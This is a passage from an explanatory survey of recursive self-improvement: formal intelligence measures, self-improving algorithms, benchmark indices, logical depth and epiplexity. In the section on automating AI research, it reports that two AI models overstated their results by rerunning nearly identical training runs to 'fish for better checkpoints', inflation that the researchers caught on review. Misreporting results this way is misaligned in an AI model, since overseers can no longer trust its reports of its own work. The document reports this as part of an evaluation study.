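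The critics could point out that no known animal is capable of recursive self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and individual people don't improve exponentially either. Hall replied that evolution would have stopped at single-celled life if every search stalled as AM did. He also argued that Solomonoff induction allows ever better predictors, with no fixed limit. But by Legg's theorem, more general predictors must also be more complex, so a closed program could not get far through that series.

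Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, forget things and die, but the community can try many different assumptions and keep those that fit the evidence. He concluded from this that universality is possible. He thought unlimited self-improvement would therefore require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people might imagine.

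Science is good evidence that improvement can continue for centuries across many fields, but a few centuries of progress can't show that there is no limit. Scientists also constantly receive new information from experiments, so their success is weak evidence of what a closed program, which receives no outside information, could do.

### Wang's search through programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a procedure in which programs propose other programs. It starts with a finite set of programs and a score for each, where lower is better. The current program proposes another from the set, and the proposed program replaces it if the proposed program's score is lower. Wang assumes that each program proposes others with fixed probabilities, whatever happened before. The goal is to reach a target program, and a program's score is the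 expected number of proposals it takes to get from that program to the target.

Wang gives an example with four programs, where p₁ is the target. The table shows how often each of the other three proposes each program, and the resulting score.

| Current program | Proposes p₁ | Proposes p₂ | Proposes p₃ | Proposes p₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| p₃ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
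| p₄ | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

If p₃ had to find p₁ by itself, it would need four proposals on average. The average is only 2.67 because if p₃ proposes p₂ first, p₂ takes over and finds p₁ more quickly. Even p₄, which never proposes p₁, can reach it through p₂. Unlike Mahoney's definition, this one requires each new program to be better at leading to further improvements.

The definition of the score is circular, because the expected number of proposals depends on which replacements the procedure accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang solves this by working backwards from the target, which gets a score of 0. The program that would reach the target soonest is scored next. The calculation then includes routes through that program and fixes the score of whichever remaining program is now closest, and so on. Wang proves that the scores never fall as the calculation goes on,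 so the earlier ones stay correct. A consistent score therefore exists, and a computer can calculate it.

Wang simulated sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The starting program proposed all of them equally often, and each of the others proposed between 10 and 100 random ones. Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of proposals, so the search time grew logarithmically with the number of programs. The procedure reached the target in all 100 runs with a million programs. Simple guessing would take about a million proposals on average.

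The structure of the simulation helps explain this speed. On average, about 55 programs can propose the target, about 55 can propose each of those, and so on. Four steps are enough to reach the target from almost any program in a set of a million. The score indicates which steps lead toward the target. Identifying one program among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, and each comparison of scores provides one.

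Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores takes longer than finding the target by checking every program. The result therefore shows that self-improvement can be fast given an accurate score of which programs will lead to good successors, but not how a real system could get that score. Wang suggests testing programs on design tasks, much as STOP later did, and leaves open what happens if the score is noisy or biased. Since the set of programs is finite, improvement also ends once the procedure reaches the target.

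### Sorting that improves with experience

Ordinary learning can provide the information that Wang's procedure requires. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2009) proves that a sorting program can learn from the lists it receives until it is about as fast as possible for lists of that kind.

Suppose a program sorts the daily sales figures of n shops. Each shop's figure comes from its own unknown distribution, independently of the others. After training, the program's average running time is at most proportional to

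n + H

where H is the entropy of the sorted order, or the average uncertainty about which order the shops will be in. Any program that sorts by comparisons needs at least H of them on average. This is because the answers to its yes-or-no comparisons identify the order, so they serve as a code for it, and Shannon proved that no such code can average fewer than H bits. It also takes about n steps just to write out the sorted list.

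For a million shops, training starts with 20 days of sales figures. The program sorts them all together and keeps every twentieth one. These numbers divide the range of possible sales into about a million intervals, and on average only a few of the next day's figures will fall into each.

Over further days, the program records which intervals each shop's figures fall into. It then builds a search tree for each shop that checks the most common intervals first. To sort a new list, it uses the trees to place each figure in its interval, then sorts the few figures within each interval. Until the trees are ready, it uses an ordinary sorting method.

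The gain can be large even when no single list shows any pattern. Suppose each shop has two possible sales figures, originally chosen at random, and is equally likely to record either one each day. Each day's list looks randomly ordered, so a method that relies on lists being nearly sorted gains nothing. But n shops can produce at most 2^n orders, so H is at most n bits. For a million shops, the theoretical minimum falls from about 18.5 million comparisons for a completely random order to at most a million. An ordinary search through a million intervals takes about 20 comparisons per shop, while a trained tree only has to distinguish between two intervals.

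There is no such gain if every order is equally likely, because H is then at its maximum. Independence between the numbers also matters. Ailon and colleagues prove that a program able to learn any distribution, however the numbers depend on each other, would need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the list.

However, some dependence between the numbers is manageable. *A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) allows hidden groups of numbers, where one unknown variable determines all the numbers in each group. For example, the temperature in each town might determine the sales of every shop there. If the relationships are regular enough, the program can still reach a running time proportional to n + H, after a training period that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

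These programs are self-improving in Yampolskiy's sense, but not recursively self-improving, because their learning procedure never changes. They get their information from the lists they sort, and they stop improving near a limit set by the entropy. If the shops' sales patterns change substantially, the programs have to train again.

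## How to tell whether a program has improved itself

Claims about general self-improvement need a measure that covers many tasks. Chalmers's induction assumes a quantity of intelligence that rises by at least δ with each machine, and Wang's procedure needs an accurate score for every program. Mahoney's definition allows any score, so the same program can improve by one measure while it stays the same or gets worse by another.

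### The universal intelligence measure

The best-known general measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. E contains every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1.

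The limit on total reward determines how early rewards are weighed against later ones. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 rounds. If the total can't exceed 1, rewards have to shrink eventually, and how much the early rounds count depends on the environment.

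The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which differs from how hard it is to do well there. For example, an environment with very intricate observations is complex but easy if the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

A small example shows how the sum works. Two agents can either rest or climb in each round. One always rests, and the other alternates, starting with a climb. The third environment in the table is Legg and Hutter's playground slide, where an agent that climbs slides down in the next round. In round k, an agent receives a reward of 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and 2^(−k) for sliding down. The complexities are made up.

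| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Always rests | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2^(−k) for resting in round k | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pays 2^(−k) for changing action in round k | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

Over these three environments, the resting agent scores about 0.125 and the alternating agent about 0.059. The resting agent scores higher even though it earns less in two of the three, because the one where it earns more has the most weight. The full measure also includes every other computable environment.

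Neither of these agents learns. Legg and Hutter argue that the measure ranks simple learners sensibly. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation should beat one that acts at random. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds should do better, and one that also plans a step ahead better still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would rank below even the simplest table learner because it can only play chess.

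That ranking makes sense for general intelligence, but it also means that most practical improvements barely change the score. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe chess as an environment, a program that went from terrible to perfect play and changed in no other way would raise its score by less than 10^(−301).

### A maximum that no program reaches

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. In each round, AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can do this, because K is uncomputable.

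However, according to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so a program could store AIXI's actions for the first k rounds, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose very little if k is large enough. There are therefore endless series of programs whose scores keep rising towards the maximum, much like the improving sequence whose scores approached 1. But no general method can work out which actions to store, and the table of actions would be enormous. Even if an agent could observe only two different things per round, a table for 100 rounds would need about 10^30 entries.

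A program can't calculate its own score either. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs as environments and averaging the agent's rewards. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". More computation brings the estimate closer to the true score, but doesn't show how close it is.

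Small improvements are hard to detect this way. If two versions' average rewards differ by 0.01 and their rewards vary as much as possible, distinguishing the difference from chance could take about 20,000 random environments per version. Using the same environments for both would usually reduce that number.

### Rigging the reference machine

K depends on the choice of universal machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose a different machine gave the three environments in the table complexities of 8, 3 and 5 bits instead of 3, 5 and 8. The resting agent would then score about 0.006 and the alternating agent about 0.074, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

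The choice of machine hardly matters for a very long string, but a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter knew the ranking could shift, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score close to zero when measured with another. In one environment, an agent that starts with the same action as this AIXI never receives any reward afterwards, while an agent that starts with any other action always receives the maximum. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Measured with this second machine, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

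They can also give a useless agent a score as close to the maximum as one likes. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can add a heavily weighted environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that departs from the policy. An AIXI built on the same machine will also do nothing as long as it expects some small reward from doing so. Since it never tries anything else, it never learns that acting would not have ended its rewards.

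Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. It would not help much to require that the rigged machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. In the second construction, with a tolerance of 0.001, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the favoured policy is simple.

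Another theorem is that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents act differently after some sequence of events, there is an environment that produces those events and then rewards one of them forever and the other never. Any rewrite that changes a program's actions therefore makes it worse in some environment. This is compatible with the result that every computable predictor has a strictly more general rival, because the rival can make one extra mistake and still count as more general, while a single wrong action in these environments can eliminate all future reward.

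As with the no-free-lunch averages, the result depends on including worlds designed to defeat a particular agent. Anyone who claims that a program has improved must decide how much weight to give each environment. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects their justification for the weights.

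### Testing abilities above one's own

Even with an agreed set of tasks, a self-improving program may have to judge a successor that is better than it is. This is sometimes easy. A program can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, have its successor factor the product, and check the answer, even if it could never have found the factors itself. A chess program can detect that its successor is stronger by playing against it and losing. But a program that can't distinguish a promising research plan from a mediocre one can't recognize when its successor produces a better one. And if both versions score perfectly on every task the program can devise, it can't detect a difference between them.

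It would help to have tests of known difficulty. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test asks people or programs to continue sequences, and grades each sequence by a quantity that Leonid Levin introduced:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂(time(p)) over all programs p that print x

A 20-bit program that runs for about 1,000 steps counts as 30, because 1,000 is about 2^10. Unlike K, Kt is computable. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that in early trials, people's results were related to both the calculated difficulty and their IQ test scores.

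A program could use such a scale to check whether its successor solves problems of difficulty 25 when it could only manage 20 itself. But the scale is hard to extend, because confirming that a sequence has difficulty h means ruling out every program that would give it a lower difficulty. By direct search this takes around 2^h steps, which is about a trillion for a difficulty of 40 and 10^24 for 80. A program can easily produce sequences that look harder than this, but it has no easy way to confirm that they are.

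*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes this as the only formal definition of intelligence known to have produced a usable test. It also mentions the criticism that the test is passive, because a sequence doesn't respond to the test-taker's actions. A program could become excellent at continuing sequences without learning to plan or experiment.

### More skill from more practice

Under the measures so far, an agent has improved if it becomes better at its tasks, however it did so. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's starting knowledge, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone doesn't count, because a designer can make a system skilful at almost anything by giving it enough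 data or built-in knowledge.

Suppose a program reaches a certain level at Go after a million games. If it plays nine million more and becomes stronger, it has gained skill, but by Chollet's measure it isn't necessarily more intelligent. If it instead rewrites its learning method, and a fresh copy reaches the original level after 100,000 games, its intelligence has increased by that measure. Chollet's measure is therefore closer to recursive self-improvement than a score for skill is, because it is based on the process that produces the skill.

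It is less clear how to count the experience that went into the rewrite. If the program needed ten million games to discover the better learning method, it has used far more experience in total than before. It saves experience overall only if it goes on to learn enough other games with the new method.

Chollet tests for this ability with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, a program could train itself to do well on the puzzles without becoming more generally intelligent, which is the problem Chollet wanted to avoid.

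### Does running faster count?

An optimising compiler can make an AI program run twice as fast without changing any of its actions. Legg and Hutter's formula gives both versions the same intelligence score, because the score doesn't depend on how long the program takes to choose each action.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society and its surroundings ran a thousand times faster, people outside would see a century of its history pass in about five weeks. The inhabitants would notice no change unless they looked at the outside world.

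*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes the "fast thinking dog" among Toby Walsh's arguments against an inevitable singularity. However fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. This is a fair objection to always treating speed as intelligence, but some programs do become more capable when they run faster, such as a chess program that searches every line of play or the compiler with a ten-minute deadline. Whether a gain in speed counts as a gain in ability therefore depends on whether the test is timed and how the program uses the extra steps.

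### A measure that falls with every generation

Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines a measure by which a machine designed by a single predecessor must be less intelligent than that predecessor. The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal larger than all of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. A program can describe an ordinal by listing descriptions of smaller ones, but it may be very hard to tell whether a given program does describe one. An agent's score is roughly the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose descriptions it can recognise as valid.

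Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is never wrong. A can then write a program that runs B and lists every ordinal description B recognises. Because A knows these descriptions are all correct, it also knows that the program describes an ordinal larger than any on the list, so A always has a higher score than B. For example, if B recognises descriptions of every ordinal below ω + ω, A can recognise a description of ω + ω itself.

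If A designed B alone, A presumably knows B's code, so A scores higher than B. The same applies when B designs C. Such a chain must end, because a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. For example, an agent with a score of ω + 2 might design one with a score of ω + 1, which might design one with a score of ω. The next agent's score must be finite, perhaps a billion, and at most a billion generations can follow it.

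In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) compares this to the biological principle that an endless line of organisms must occasionally include one with more than one parent. He asks whether an AI can create a more intelligent AI and answers "Not without outside help", for this type of intelligence and under idealised assumptions. His earlier paper concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

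The assumptions are very strong, since the agents have unlimited time and get credit for everything they could work out by running their creations. By that standard, the programmers of a chess engine would be at least as good at chess as the engine, because they know its code, but in practice they lose to it. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction also ignored time.

The designer must also know that its creation is never wrong. If an agent that copied itself exactly knew both its own code and its own reliability, the theorem would imply that it scores higher than itself, which is impossible. So no agent of this kind can know both. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that rewrites a small part of itself and keeps the new version because it passes some tests, since that program doesn't know that its successor is never wrong. The theorem also doesn't rule out two designers who each know only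 half the code. The 2019 paper also considers the objection that a designer knows its creation's code only at the moment of creation, and the creation might then learn from the world.

### Benchmark indices in late 2026

None of these formal measures is in regular use for the leading AI models. Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A single benchmark soon stops being useful because the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several. If most models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, a new model that does well on the harder one will get a high index score even if it never took the easier one.

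From September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, the highest score on the index rose by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models gained about 6. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, above the previous record of 169 and above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, acknowledge that AI could speed up progress by contributing to AI research, but call the score "just one data point".

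The previous record belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee had scored Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so a revision to one model's score can be more than half the size of a record jump. In Lee's separate scores for two fields, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A developer who wanted a model to rewrite its own code might reasonably have preferred Claude Fable 5.1, even though its overall score was lower.

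The units are also arbitrary. Under the statistical model, the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 160 to 170, but the two may not be equal in any other sense. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't show whether ability is improving steadily or accelerating.

People wrote the tasks, and their choices affect what a high score implies. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, their makers often calibrate them against earlier models rather than people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. They also tried models on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, for *How good are Fable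 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A model's score on such tasks also reflects the contributions of the people, computers and earlier models that produced it, which the index doesn't separate. To find out whether a system has become better at improving itself, one would have to give the old and new versions the same resources, ask each to produce a successor, and compare the successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

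In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test that comes closer to this. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which both scored above 160 on the index, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a model. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of that method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and the model seems to have produced it by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

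Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its working as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". If the scores from ten runs of the same method are normally distributed, the best run will score on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. A self-improving program that keeps whichever version scores highest will overestimate its improvement in the same way unless it tests that version again on new tasks. In this case Owen and Bye found the inflated results because researchers checked the submissions themselves.

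## What computation adds when no new information comes in

Kolmogorov complexity, K, ignores running time, so by this measure the rules of Go and a perfect Go player contain nearly the same information. The player needs only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play, but a full-size board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so nobody will ever finish that search. Measures that include running time better show how much a program can gain by calculating and how long the calculation takes.

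### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go was hard for programmers because nobody could write down good rules of thumb for judging a position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs had to learn to judge positions instead. AlphaGo learned from databases of games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from games against itself. AlphaZero, a more general version, used self-play to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

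*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what AlphaZero was given. It had the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games, and a neural network with inputs and outputs arranged in a grid like the board. The researchers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to its choices, and cut off very long games. AlphaZero had no human games, opening book or table of piece values.

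For each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the result. Before moving, AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that have a high p, that have led to good positions or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they reflect what happens several moves later. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

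(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to predict results, and to choose immediately the moves it previously found by searching. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network then learns in turn. AlphaGo Zero worked in much the same way, except that a new version took over the self-play only if it won at least 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier one.

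| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined for years. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero won by making better choices about which positions to examine. During training, it also discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often.

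Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. If all 5,000 ran for the full 34 hours, a single chip would have needed more than 19 years to generate the Go games.

The rules of the game count as an external signal because they determine who won, but they are short and AlphaZero had them from the start. If its random choices came from a generator with a short seed, the training program, rules, seed and number of steps together describe the trained network completely. The weights take up megabytes, but nearly all of that is redundant when measured by Kolmogorov complexity (K). Someone who had only the short description would still have to repeat all the training to recover the weights.

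### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the work it takes to produce an object from a short description. The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is almost as short as the shortest one. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, give a formula equivalent to

depthₛ(x) = the smallest t such that some program p prints x within t steps and length(p) < K(x) + s

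The number s is called the significance level, and it determines how much longer than the shortest program p may be.

A string is deep only if it has a short description and every program near that length takes a long time to print it. A string of 1,000 zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of 1,000 coin flips is almost certainly shallow too, because no program for it is much shorter than the record. A program that contains the record and prints it is therefore almost the shortest, and it finishes at once.

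The significance level is needed because a few extra bits can save a lot of time. Suppose a program scrambles a 256-bit number 10^15 times, then uses the final value to generate a million bits of output. At a billion scramblings per second, this takes about 12 days. A program that stored the final value instead of calculating it would be about 256 bits longer but would finish almost immediately. If there is no other shortcut, the output is deep at a significance level of 100 bits and shallow at 300.

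*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives a closely related definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. An explanation in which the object arose in fewer than d steps therefore contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. If each bit halves an explanation's probability, 20 bits make it about a million times less likely.

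Antunes and colleagues construct a string that has a short description but takes exponential time to produce. Their procedure runs every program of up to 998 bits for 2^1000 steps and lists what the programs print. There are fewer than 2^999 such programs, so the list contains fewer than half of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. The procedure then outputs the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, that is not on the list.

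The program that does this is short, because it contains only the number 1,000 and some fixed instructions, but it runs for about 2^1999 steps. Any program that prints the same string within 2^1000 steps must have at least 999 bits, since the string would otherwise be on the list. So if the instructions take up less than about 480 bits, the string's depth at a significance of 500 bits is more than 2^1000 steps.

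### The slow-growth law

Bennett proved the slow-growth law, which states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. To sketch the proof, suppose a 1,000-bit program f quickly turns x into y, and y is deep with 5,000 bits of significance. Take any fast program p that prints x. Running p and then f prints y quickly, so the two programs together must be compressible by 5,000 bits. At most about 1,000 of those bits can come from f, so p alone can be compressed by about 4,000. Since this holds for every fast program that prints x, x was already deep.

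A fast process that makes random choices can produce a deep object by luck, but the probability is small.

The depth of a result is the minimum running time over all programs that produce it and are close to the shortest possible length, including those that use the fastest algorithms. A self-improving program therefore can't reach a deep result sooner by finding a better algorithm, unless that algorithm contains enough extra bits to act as a shortcut. But the law allows depth to increase without limit if the program keeps calculating, and it allows deep results to be copied quickly. A network that took years of chip time to train can be duplicated in seconds, so each version of a program can reuse the work of earlier versions.

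The law is hard to apply to a particular system because K is uncomputable and no general method can confirm that an object is deep. For example, AlphaZero's network took a lot of computation to produce, but some equally short program might produce an equally good network much faster.

### Levin's Kt and computational depth

Levin's Kt, which Hernández-Orallo used to grade his test questions by difficulty, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit.

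Antunes and colleagues instead subtract one complexity from another. Let K(x, t) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Their computational depth is

K(x, t) − K(x)

or the number of extra bits a program needs to meet the deadline. The table compares the measures for three strings of 1,000 bits. It leaves out the fixed cost of the instructions, and uses a significance level of 500 bits and a deadline of 2^1000 steps.

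| String | K | Kt | Logical depth | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 bits | 30 bits | 1,000 steps | 0 bits |
| Coin flips | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | 1,000 steps | 0 bits |
| First string not on the list | 20 bits | 1,010 bits | Over 2^1000 steps | 980 bits |

K gives the zeros and the unlisted string the same value, although the unlisted string takes far longer to produce from its short description. Kt reflects this difficulty, but it gives the unlisted string and the coin flips the same value. Logical depth and computational depth both separate the unlisted string from the other two. Logical depth measures the time required, while computational depth measures the number of bits that would make that time unnecessary. Computational depth needs no significance level, but it does require choosing a deadline.

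Computational depth also helps estimate how hard problems are on average. Suppose a program's inputs come from fast processes, so that input x has probability 2^−K(x, t). If the program spends 2^d steps on an input with a computational depth of d bits, the time multiplied by the probability is 2^−K(x), and these products add up to less than 1 over all inputs. The program can therefore spend a million steps on an input with a depth of 20 bits and still be fast on average, because deep inputs are rare. The result doesn't apply if someone deliberately picks deep inputs.

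A version of the slow-growth law holds for computational depth, but it depends on certain standard but unproven assumptions about hard problems. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase a string's depth if these assumptions are true, and that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

No kind of depth measures usefulness. Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and its first 1,000 binary digits are enough to determine whether any given program of up to 1,000 bits halts. But those digits are incompressible, so they have as little depth as a sequence of coin flips.

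### Epiplexity

All these measures describe a string from the point of view of someone who could find its best program, which a learner usually can't do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

The observer may use only models that run within some time limit T. Using a model P to describe data X takes

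length(P) + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

bits. The second term is the cost of recording whatever the model fails to predict. Let P* be the model with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, S_T, and the cost of recording what it fails to predict is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. Epiplexity is therefore the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is the part that looks random to it. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an endlessly repeating pattern has little of either.

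The results depend on how much computing time the observer has. Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, and its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly more than 256. Its computational depth is close to zero because the generator is fast. But if the generator is secure, no observer with a realistic amount of time can distinguish the output from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

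### Three paradoxes of information

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to explain three results of classical information theory that seem to conflict with practice.

The data-processing inequality and the bound on Kolmogorov complexity imply that a deterministic computation adds almost no information, yet AlphaZero learned a lot from the rules of chess. A pseudorandom generator explains part of this, because it is deterministic but greatly increases the entropy seen by an observer with limited computing power. But the added entropy is noise, which doesn't help a self-improving program because it needs more structure.

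Classical theory also implies that learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. For an observer with limited computation, the order can matter a great deal. After seeing two large primes, it can easily predict their product, but it can't recover the primes from the product alone.

A model trained to predict data can learn structure that is absent from the process that generated the data, even though that process is already a perfect model of the data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about a murder mystery that names the culprit near the end. To predict the name, a reader must work it out from the clues, a step the author may have skipped by picking the murderer first and inventing the clues afterwards.

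### How to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible models, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each has absorbed. The simpler method uses the loss, the number of bits needed to encode each new batch of data with the network before training on it. The estimate is the total by which these losses exceed the final loss. If the loss on four successive batches is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The estimate is low for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

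This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. This gives an actual code from which someone could reconstruct the student within a known time, but the method takes 2 to 10 times as long to run. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two rank most data sets similarly.

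### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether simple calculations create learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are either on or off. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes only eight bits. Given the starting row, language models had to predict the row 48 steps later.

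| Rule | Behaviour | Unpredictable content | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex | Medium | High |

Producing the data took the same number of steps in each case, but a program that trained itself on the output of rule 30 would learn nothing useful. The amount of computation alone therefore doesn't determine how much there is to learn.

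With rule 54, what a model learned also depended on how much computation it had. Below a certain budget, the best models predicted the final row directly, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above that budget, applying the rule one step at a time worked better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. The large collection of patterns was useful only to a model without enough computation to run the simulation. Similarly, a Go player with unlimited time would not need AlphaZero's judgement.

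In another experiment, some models were trained on chess games recorded as the moves followed by the final position, and others on records with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. This order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small budgets. After further training, both kinds of model were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

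To test the murder-mystery idea, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from random tables that specified how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another. They then hid part of each table from the models. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly hidden, because the models learned both to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, whereas the generating program never had to estimate anything.

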